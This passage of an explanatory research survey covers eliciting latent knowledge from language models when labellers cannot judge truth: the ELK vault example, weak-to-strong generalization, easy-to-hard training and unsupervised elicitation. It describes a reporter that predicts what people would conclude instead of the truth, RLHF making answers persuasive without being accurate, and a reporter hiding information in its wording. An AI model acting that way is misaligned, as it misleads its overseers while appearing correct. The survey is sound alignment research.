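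| Checking the result | 100 to 1,000 for each kind of question | 8 to 28 datasets in the broader studies | The test questions share the training data's shortcuts |

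## What if the labellers cannot tell what is true?

All these label counts assume that somebody can label each example correctly, but often nobody can. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) point to specialised physics problems that people who have or are studying for PhDs get wrong as much as 40% of the time. Even a correct label records what a person concluded, so a model could learn to predict people's conclusions instead of the truth. Nobody would notice until the model had information that people lacked.

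### Reporting the truth or predicting the labeller

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's defences. Its predictor uses the camera footage so far and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted footage and choose plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. But under some plans, a thief would swap the diamond for a perfect fake, and the footage would look just as good.

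To predict the footage correctly, the predictor presumably has to infer that the swap will happen. Developers could therefore add a reporter, a second part that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases that people had labelled. The argument that this may fail goes as follows.

1. The predictor represents facts that the footage doesn't show, such as a swap.
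2. People can reliably label only the cases they can judge for themselves.
3. In those cases, what happened is also what a person would conclude.
4. A reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge into an answer therefore gives the same answers, in those cases, as a reporter that predicts what a person would conclude.
5. Training rewards a reporter only for matching the labels, so the labels do not favour either one.

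Christiano and colleagues call a reporter a direct translator if it translates what the predictor knows, and a human simulator if it predicts what a person would conclude.

| What happens | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | It is there | "Yes" is false, so "No" | "Yes" |

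People can reliably label only the cases in the top two rows, and these cases won't distinguish the reporters, however many the training set includes. Mistaken labels are worse because they favour the human simulator. If something fools people into mislabelling 2% of 1,000 examples, the direct translator will disagree with 20 labels and the human simulator with none. With 10,000 examples, the direct translator will disagree with 200, so collecting more labels of this kind only strengthens the case for the wrong reporter.

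The argument shows only that training could produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would more naturally produce a translator, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can describe a believable failure.

Training on human feedback may already cause a milder version of this problem. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wen and others showing that such training can make models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. A rater who can't find the mistake in a persuasive answer will reward it as if it were right.

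### Better labels and other ways out

One remedy is to collect correct labels for cases that would fool an observer. Someone could carry out a swap and label the result, since they would know what happened. These labels would rule out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an extremely careful observer who checks for every trick a person could devise. That reporter would match all the labels and still miss a trick that relied on physics no human understands.

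Christiano and colleagues argue that AI assistants might not be able to teach the labellers enough, because training might give the predictor knowledge faster than any practical assistant could explain it. People could instead adopt the predictor's own model of the world, but they could no longer answer the question if that model had no concept of "diamond". Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data are not enough, and that something else about the training has to favour the direct translator.

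The Alignment Research Center, which published the ELK report, offered prizes for ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* sorts most of them into families and gives a counterexample to each.

| Favour a reporter that... | How a bad reporter could still win |
|---|---|
| Gives different answers when hidden facts differ | It picks at random among the possibilities the footage allows |
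| Is no help in predicting people | It simulates a person in a scrambled form that nobody can reuse |
| Gives answers that help another AI system | It hides extra information in how it words or chooses its answers |
| Uses few of the predictor's activations | Predicting a person may take fewer activations than finding the truth |

Another proposal was to penalise abrupt changes of answer. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a screen that shows a film of the untouched room. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two camera frames. The human simulator's answer, which was "gone" for the first nine attempts, switches to "there", while the direct translator's answer stays "gone". A penalty on sudden switches would favour the direct translator if similar situations produce similar activations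 in the predictor, but they may not. If the predictor stores facts as something like sentences, adding the word "not" would barely change its activations even though the situation described is very different.

The Center acknowledges that some of these counterexamples rest on pessimistic assumptions, and part of the $274,000 it paid out went to proposals that could be defeated only under such assumptions. The counterexamples show that success is not guaranteed, but they provide little evidence of how often an ordinary model would fail.

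The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests finding the reason why the diamond appears on camera in cases without tampering, then testing whether the same reason explains its appearance in a new case. A fake would look right for a different reason, so nobody would have to label it. Such explanations are difficult to find inside a large model.

A more hopeful view is that truth has a structure that makes it easy to recognise inside a model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that strong models should already represent the concepts developers care about, so labels need only bring them out. They list properties of the right answers that one can check without knowing the answers. The right answers should be logically consistent, come naturally to the model, and contradict the labels where the labels are wrong.

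Consistency alone isn't enough. The opinions of Alice, the character who dislikes companies, showed this for contrast-consistent search (CCS). But a model may have use for only a few complete sets of opinions, such as its own and those of a typical person, and telling two or three candidates apart takes very little information. On questions no human can answer, a feature that tracks human opinion should indicate uncertainty, while one that tracks the model's own knowledge should often indicate confidence. Whether this would distinguish them depends on how models represent things nobody has written down, which is hard to test on models that learned mostly from human text.

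### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns and colleagues looked for a version of the problem that they could study with existing models. They used a weak model in place of the human labeller. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on the results. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

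PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that gave exactly the same answers as its teacher would have recovered none of it.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used millions of times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest.

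| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, covering ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, and sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

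Students nearly always beat their teachers, which is surprising because training rewarded them only for matching their teachers' labels. But they did worst at judging chatbot answers, the task most like checking open-ended claims.

Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language datasets by adding a training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the share recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%.

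Students picked up some of their teachers' mistakes, though larger students copied fewer than smaller ones. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the share recovered on the language datasets by 15 percentage points, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

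Fine-tuning a model on flawed labels also made the truth easier to read from its activations. On some of the language datasets, linear probes fitted with correct labels were right 72% of the time. This rose to 78% when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the weak teacher's labels, not far from the 82% they got by fine-tuning it on correct ones. Flawed labels might therefore help prepare a model for a task, so that a probe fitted with correct labels can then pick out the right answer more often.

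The comparison with human labellers is probably too optimistic, for two reasons that Burns and colleagues give. First, GPT-4 never learned to imitate small language models, whereas language models spend all of pretraining learning to predict what people write, so they should learn to simulate a human labeller far more easily. Second, the pretraining text probably contained answers to many of the test questions, which may make that knowledge easier to bring out than knowledge a model works out for itself.

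Later theory gives some support to the first worry. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) finds that a student's gain in accuracy roughly equals its disagreement with its teacher, so a perfect human simulator would gain nothing. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. A language model can represent popular myths very well, so it may inherit them from its labellers.

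Researchers still explain the basic effect in different ways. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists theories based on the student's greater capacity, limits on how closely it fits the labels, or stopping training early. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that most studies assume clean data, but in practice both the teacher and the unlabelled examples can be biased. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that students of weak teachers still fall short of models trained on correct labels.

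### From easy questions to hard ones

A curator can avoid bad labels by labelling only easy questions. Hase and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to answer hard questions from easy ones alone, mainly using Llama-2-70B. They measured difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps. In one comparison, the model learned from high-school science questions and was tested on college-level ones. In another, it learned from maths problems with two or three steps and was tested on problems with six to eleven.

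They calculated how much of the benefit of hard training data the easy data provided:

SGR = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

All three terms are scores on hard questions. If a model scores 68% after training on easy examples, 60% after training on no examples and 70% after training on hard examples, easy data provide 80% of the benefit of hard data. In most of the experiments the figure was between 70% and 100%, whether the team fine-tuned the model, fitted a linear probe or put eight to ten examples in the prompt. Easy data could do better than hard data when hard labels cost more or contained more mistakes. The benefit of easy data seemed to shrink when the gap in difficulty was very large.

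This is good evidence that a few labels can bring out knowledge well beyond the level of the examples. It doesn't show whether the labels select a model that reports the truth or one that predicts what an expert would say. Experts knew the answers to all the hard questions, so both models would have scored equally well.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models whose answers and knowledge differ by design. The researchers fine-tuned them to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when the name was "Alice". They then fitted probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob in the prompt. The key test used only questions where Alice's and Bob's answers differ, so an AUROC of 1 meant that a probe's scores matched the truth and 0 meant that they matched Bob's answers.

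The probes recovered the truth on Bob's hard questions to a significant extent, and did slightly worse when fitted on easy questions alone. But in Jayabahu's experiment with allies and rivals, probes fitted on honest answers tracked the answer the model was supposed to give. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference. Jayabahu's most striking failure came from the final layer, while the main results for Alice and Bob came from the earliest layer that carried useful information. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats the Alice and Bob experiments on models with a different architecture.

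Few people share Bob's errors, and a well-informed person would agree with Alice. A probe that tracked what well-informed people believe would therefore pass a test based on Bob's errors as easily as one that tracked the truth. A harder test would use questions that the model gets right and experts get wrong.

### Labels that a model writes for itself

If human labels can point to the wrong concept, developers could try to do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label the examples and then fine-tune it on its own labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for the set of labels D with the highest score:

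U(D) = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability the model assigns to that label given all the other labelled examples. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled "true", and α sets the balance between the two terms.

The search starts with about eight random labels. The program picks another example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the existing labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the total score rises. It usually rejects changes that lower the score, and accepts them less often as the search goes on. It can also return to earlier examples and correct their labels.

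Suppose the examples are "Paris is in France", "Goldfish have a three-second memory" and "Breaking a mirror brings bad luck". Labelling them true, false and false fits a single concept, truth, so the model might give each label a probability of 0.9. The log probabilities would then sum to 3 ln 0.9, or −0.32. Changing only the goldfish label to true would break the pattern. If that label's probability fell to 0.2 and the others stayed at 0.9, the sum would be −1.82. But labelling all three statements true also fits a single concept, common belief, and might score as well as the correct labels. Which of these two labellings scores higher depends on which concept is more natural to the model.

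The table shows the accuracy of Llama models after fine-tuning on labels from different sources.

| Source of labels | TruthfulQA | Choosing the better chatbot answer | Guessing a blogger's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, with ICM | 90.9% | 68.0% | 79.7% |
| Answer key | 92.0% | – | 80.5% |
| Human annotators | – | 65.5% | – |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 65.2% | 77.0% |

On TruthfulQA, the model's own labels were almost as good as the benchmark's answer key, while CCS reached only 63.0%. Wen and colleagues did not test ordinary annotators' labels on this benchmark, so the result doesn't show whether ICM would beat people who believe some of the myths. The gender task is closer to the vault problem, because the annotators were right only 60% of the time. The model did far better, so it had not simply learned to predict their guesses.

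Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM should fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's judgment of a poem doesn't depend on whether it mentions the sun. ICM can select a concept that is already prominent in the model, but it can't convey an arbitrary preference like this one, which a person could probably have conveyed with a few labelled pairs.

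### What the follow-ups found

Simpler methods do nearly as well on some of these tasks. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put four examples with random labels in the prompt, and accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by about 13 percentage points. These examples, like the solved ones in Mallen and Belrose's prompts, probably just made the task clearer. Fine-tuning on a model's first guesses with contradictions removed almost matched training on correct labels for maths and chatbot answers, though not for TruthfulQA.

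They also found a possible leak in the TruthfulQA result. The rule for contradictions used the answer key to decide which answers to a question had to share a label. If five wrong answers must share a label, a model that recognises one as absurd can label the other four correctly without judging them. Wen and colleagues found only moderately worse results on TruthfulQA without the rule, so the leak can't explain the whole result, but the 90.9% is probably somewhat too high.

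Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results on two other tasks. With the published code, the accuracy of the labels for chatbot answers rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Without correct labels to compare against, nobody would know when to stop the search. One of ICM's authors had earlier replicated the findings with separate code on a different model, so the method can work, but it may be unstable.

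Canavan and colleagues then tested related methods on data with another prominent feature that the methods could pick up instead of truth. They did not run ICM, but they included a prompting method that needs less compute and, like ICM, feeds a model's own labels back to it, a probe fitted on labelled comparisons between numbers, and CCS. In one test, each maths problem came with a remark that a professor had given a particular answer, which was right or wrong at random. The remark lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation, a less prominent distraction, usually lowered it by less than five.

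Political statements gave a worse result. Canavan and colleagues asked the model whether each statement was factually correct, but with every method except one kind of ensemble, its labels matched the statement's political leaning, the more prominent concept, better than its accuracy.

The methods also gave political opinions, which have no correct answer, about as much confidence as maths problems. This suggests that confidence may not distinguish a model's knowledge from human opinion. Combining the label-free methods with labelled easy examples helped in some cases but did not reliably solve any of these problems.

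Easy labels gave one encouraging result, on the task of recognising malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the available examples were harmless. With Llama-3.1-70B, the probe fitted on number comparisons had an AUROC of 0.87, while no label-free method exceeded 0.75. With the 8-billion-parameter version, the number-comparison probe scored only 0.67.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes that methods like ICM should work when the pretrained model is already a good approximation to whatever produced the correct answers. The method then needs no new labels because pretraining has in effect supplied them. For truth, that means relying on what people wrote, including their misconceptions about goldfish and mirrors. Where people consistently make the same mistake, a coherent set of labels may repeat it. Canavan and colleagues warn that developers without correct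 labels might not find out until the system had done serious harm.
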